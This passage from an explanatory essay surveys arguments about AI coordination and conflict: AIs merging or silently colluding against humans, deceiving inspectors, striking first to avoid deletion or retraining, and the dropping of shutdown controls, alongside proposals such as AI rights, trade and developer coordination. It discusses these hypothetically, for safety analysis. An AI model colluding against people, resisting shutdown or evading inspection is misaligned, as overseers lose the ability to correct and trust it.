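The supplement compares the humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should buy only if more than 80 per cent of the cars on offer work. But sellers who notice that the buyer can't tell will offer their broken cars, which worsens the odds. The AI could offer tools for inspecting its network, but the humans would have to trust the tools.

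This argument is mainly a reason to doubt that humans could be an independent party, but it is also a reason to doubt that an AI could reliably represent them. If people can't predict how an AI will behave once it is more capable, they can't be sure that their own AI representative will stay loyal.

### Merging and silent cooperation

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because of hidden information. Merging avoids some of these costs but makes it harder to ensure that managers act in the owners' interests. Wei Dai (2008) suggested in *trade or merge?* that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to replace them. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai wrote that AIs would probably coordinate more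 easily than humans and on a larger scale. They might, for example, combine their utility functions, the rules each AI uses to score how desirable an outcome is.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, value a piece of land at 10 and 3 respectively, and a computer cluster at 2 and 9. If they merge into one AI that gives both their goals equal weight, it will use the land for A's goal and the cluster for B's, for a total value of 19. Nobody has to enforce a contract, because only one AI remains. A human who had owned both the land and the cluster would get nothing, since the merged AI gives her goals no weight.

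Some people hope to control rival AIs by playing them off against each other, for instance by having one supervise another. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that this would fail even if the AIs could not exchange messages:

1. For any goal and situation, some action is best, so AIs that reason better will reason more alike.
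2. Each AI can therefore predict the others by examining its own reasoning.
3. Each sees that if it decides to side with the others and share the gains honestly, they will decide the same.
4. They all do so, and there is no message for humans to intercept.

Ruthenis compares this to a police interrogation. Two suspects who know each other well might invent matching alibis without planning them. A third suspect whom they barely know will contradict them, even though they mean him no harm.

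Ruthenis also thinks a simpler argument is enough: powerful parties communicate more easily with each other than with weaker ones. Suppose a tribal leader tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The two powers meet with each other many times between their meetings with her. They work out her scheme, use her offer as a bargaining chip, and make each other counter-offers that she can't match.

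| Argument | What it requires | Roles it threatens most |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection or a jointly built AI | AIs can verify each other's designs, humans can't, and humans have little to offer or threaten | Independent party |
| Merging | AIs can isolate their goals, agree on weights and transfer resources safely | Independent party, veto |
| Silent cooperation | AIs reason alike, know that they do, and gain by siding against humans | Informed, veto |
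| Easier communication | AIs negotiate with each other far more than with humans | Independent party, informed |

Merging AIs threatens the human veto because an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it would be hard to combine with one that doesn't. If merging brought large advantages, developers would be under pressure to remove these controls.

All four arguments also assume that no AI in the negotiation cares much about people. They don't show that the other AIs would exclude one that did. A commenter on Ruthenis's post suggested that AIs with partly human goals would form a natural coalition around human interests, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. Ruthenis conceded this was a stronger argument than the one the post had addressed. But the argument requires some developers to succeed in giving their AIs such goals, and the coalition to be strong enough to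 matter.

### Whether AIs would coordinate so well

AIs can check each other's minds only if those minds are readable. Leskelä's doubts about opaque networks apply to this kind of checking, and Gatlen's doubts about combining two AIs' goals apply to merging. Ruthenis replies that specifying an AI's values is a solvable problem, so a superintelligence should be able to solve it. Ruthenis may eventually be right, but AIs could become too capable for humans to oversee long before they can verify each other.

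Greater intelligence also helps an AI deceive, perhaps as much as it helps others detect deception. An inspector needs an advantage over the AI it inspects, and it may not have one if the two are equally capable. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a partial answer. An AI that wants a deal could rebuild itself to be easy to check, and others could refuse to deal with any AI that hadn't. But as Leskelä warns, the rebuilt AI might still have rigged something outside itself.

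AIs that trust each other completely would still have to agree on who gets what. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) gives the example of a Cuban missile crisis between a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev. Being intelligent would not settle which of many acceptable deals to choose. They might also still have different starting beliefs, so one might mistake the other's sincere threat for a bluff. They could try to agree on a fairness rule first, but each rule would favour one of them, so they would still have to agree on which rule to use. AIs that merged would have the same problem when deciding how much weight to give each one's goals.

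This is also a difficulty for Ruthenis's argument. Good reasoners may reach the same beliefs about the world because they are all describing the same world, but they may still disagree about how to divide it, because that question may have no correct answer. Torges accepts that many AIs might be reasonable enough to settle the matter by discussion, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such AIs.

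Colonial history is also less one-sided than Ruthenis's story. A commenter pointed out that colonial powers often fought each other while tribes took sides, and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, probably in part because of their choice of allies. The commenter didn't claim that colonised peoples generally ended up better off.

These doubts make a united front of AIs less likely, but they don't make people safe. AIs that can't agree may go to war, and people could die in it even if the AIs had no particular wish to harm them.

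### Giving AIs something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose protecting humans by giving AIs the legal right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, as companies can. They are concerned with AIs of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but which can't easily defeat humanity either.

Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the state will back that decision. The AI therefore has reason to strike first, and not only at the developer. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a prisoner's dilemma:

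| | AIs attack | AIs hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

A right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. In one version of the model, such a right makes AIs prefer obeying exploitative humans to attacking them. But if the humans left the AIs alone instead, the AIs would gain by attacking, so the humans would have to keep exploiting the AIs to stay safe. Small changes in the payoffs can also remove the right's benefit.

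Ordinary trade has neither problem, since each exchange is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. For instance, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. An attack is worth at most 5,000 and ends all trade, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more from trading than it could from an attack.

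That calculation values a distant trade as highly as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would generally mean only that more of them were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount per trade must be below 0.06 per cent. If the value of future trade falls by 5 per cent a year, about 90 trades a year would keep the discount per trade below that level.

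Humans would also need something to sell. Suppose an AI can produce 100 chip designs or repair 10 servers in an hour, while a human can repair only one server. The AI could produce 10 designs in the time it takes to repair one server, so it gains by paying a human anything worth less than 10 designs for the repair, even though it repairs servers ten times as fast. Economists call this comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the gains from such trade could run out, for example if AIs were short of energy and humans used more of it than their work was worth.

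The two sides may attack each other even when trade would leave them both better off. If one side expects the other to attack, it does better by attacking too, which gives it 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights would also help with this problem, because it would signal that humans intend to trade.

The proposal would make humans an independent party in their dealings with AIs. However, the model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, so it doesn't show what would happen if two AIs agreed to divide up what humans own.

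### When humans can no longer enforce the law

The strongest hope for legal protection of humans is that AIs will need law for their own dealings. Dai quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees may have little to offer, but they can live safely where the law protects everyone's property. If AIs settled their own disputes under the law that protects humans, they might be reluctant to weaken it by robbing humans.

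Humans might hope to be protected by laws that AIs need for dealing with each other, but AIs that can merge or verify each other's honesty may not need those laws. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that AIs could keep property law for themselves and leave humans out. It imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. It is easy to predict that the mice would lose control to the human residents, even though nobody can predict exactly how.

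Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They agree that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade. But they think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, because it would have to win before humans could do serious damage, including to the resources it wanted to seize.

They also argue that law does more than reflect who has power. It coordinates millions of judges, police officers and company managers, few of whom would start honouring an AI's contracts on their own initiative. That is a good reason to expect law to shape human behaviour, but a weaker reason to expect it to shape the behaviour of AIs that human courts can no longer deter.

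Rights could also help AIs reach that level of power by letting them accumulate wealth. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private. They would also impose duties, such as keeping records of how an AI uses its computing power. An AI with property and contracts has more to lose by breaking these rules than one that expects to be deleted anyway.

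The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long AIs would remain in the middle range of power. If that period is long, trade could prevent a war and give people time to prepare, but if it is short, an AI could trade peacefully until it was strong enough to attack. Humans who foresaw this might attack first, like firm B in the dispute over the cluster.

### Why humans and AIs might fight anyway

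Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to AIs of roughly human-level power. Humans and AIs would both gain from a peaceful deal, but Goldstein expects three obstacles to be unusually serious.

Humans and AIs might fail to reach a bargain because they disagree about who would win a war. They have never fought one, and an AI's test scores don't translate into a chance of victory. People might also be so sure that AIs are only tools that they never consider bargaining with them.

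AIs would probably keep getting stronger, and the most important concessions in a bargain with humans would themselves shift power. If humans let an AI improve itself a little, it will be in a better position to demand more next time, and humans gain the same kind of advantage if the AI accepts an off-switch. Neither issue has an obvious compromise that leaves the balance of power unchanged.

The third obstacle could turn a limited war into a total one. Goldstein gives an example in which limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side then expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too.

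Human enemies often solve this problem with obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. AIs might have no civilians or cities to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating such boundaries, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computer cluster.

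He also recommends designing AIs that reason more like humans, so that the two sides make similar predictions. He would vary the designs too, so that AIs find it harder to organise against people. But varied designs could also make it harder for AIs to agree, so independent development might protect people from an alliance of AIs while making a war between AIs more likely.

These points matter for humans as an independent party because they concern whether humans could make and judge credible promises. They offer little help against much stronger AIs, which Goldstein excludes because strategic models don't apply when one side is far more powerful, as when people step on anthills.

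### A shared order with no dominant player

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, is more hopeful about including humans. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of its online book, describes civilisation as a kind of superintelligence made up of people and institutions that cooperate voluntarily. It proposes admitting AIs to this system instead of building one supreme AI with the right values.

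Its model is the US Constitution, which divides power between institutions that restrain each other. If every participant is small compared with the rest, each has an interest in rules that let it benefit from the others' work. The arrangement breaks down if one participant grows almost as large as all the others together. Even a mistaken belief that a participant is about to take over could start a war, because its rivals would have reason to strike first.

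Both sides use animals as evidence. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that humans did not respect the property rights of dodos. Foresight Institute blames cruelty to animals on the lack of a framework for voluntary dealings between species, and notes that humans, unlike animals, can set boundaries before more capable beings arrive. That is an advantage, but the boundaries would last only while enough powerful participants had reason to defend them.

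AIs that restrain each other don't necessarily protect people. Two equally strong AIs might each prevent the other from taking over and still agree to divide human property between them. The chapter warns that AIs able to verify each other's code could make binding commitments that humans can't match, and so cooperate better than humans do. The arrangement it envisions is therefore safest for people whose own AIs are powerful enough to protect them, which makes being represented by such AIs more important than bargaining independently.

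### What developers can settle beforehand

People may have most influence before the AIs start negotiating. Torges argues that developers are better placed than their future AIs to prevent bargaining failures, partly because developers know less. Suppose one bargaining rule would give developer A's AI 60 and developer B's AI 40, another would do the reverse, and both AIs would get nothing if they used different rules. AIs that know which rule favours them may each insist on their own. Developers who can't tell which rule will favour whom expect 50 from either, so they care only about choosing the same one.

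Experiments with people suggest why independent training could cause such mismatches. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites a 2005 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in which the average offer among Western university students was usually 42 to 48 per cent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25 to 57 per cent, so an offer that seems generous in one society could seem insulting in another.

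Developers could coordinate the rewards and situations they use in training, though they probably couldn't insert a fairness rule directly into a neural network. They could also give the same instructions to the people who rate an AI's negotiating behaviour, or agree on a procedure for high-stakes disputes. Joint tournaments before release would show whether their AIs could reach agreements. If one developer had already released its AI, the next could test a new AI against it and adapt.

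A more ambitious option is to build one AI together, so that there are no separate AIs to bargain. Torges thinks that this would probably be better for the world, but that developers may prefer compatible systems because a joint project is harder to run. Countries built the Concorde airliner and the CERN physics laboratory together mainly to share costs, and he knows of no merger meant to solve a coordination problem like this one.

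Developers may fail to settle on compatible bargaining rules even if they understand the danger. In a close race, each may commit to a rule before seeing the other's. If they release new versions repeatedly, each may keep its own rule in the hope that the other will adapt. Competition law may also restrict what rival companies can agree to.

Compatible AIs would not necessarily serve people. Two misaligned AIs with the same fairness rule might divide the world without a fight. Developers would therefore also have to make sure that their AIs represent people, and decide which people, since a deal between two companies could leave out everyone else.

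Developers could protect the other roles by training AIs to report the terms of important deals in plain language and wait for human approval. But if only one developer did this, its AI might lose deals to faster rivals or be unable to merge with them. Both developers would need to adopt the same controls. They should find this easier to agree on before release, when neither knows whose AI would lose more by waiting for approval.
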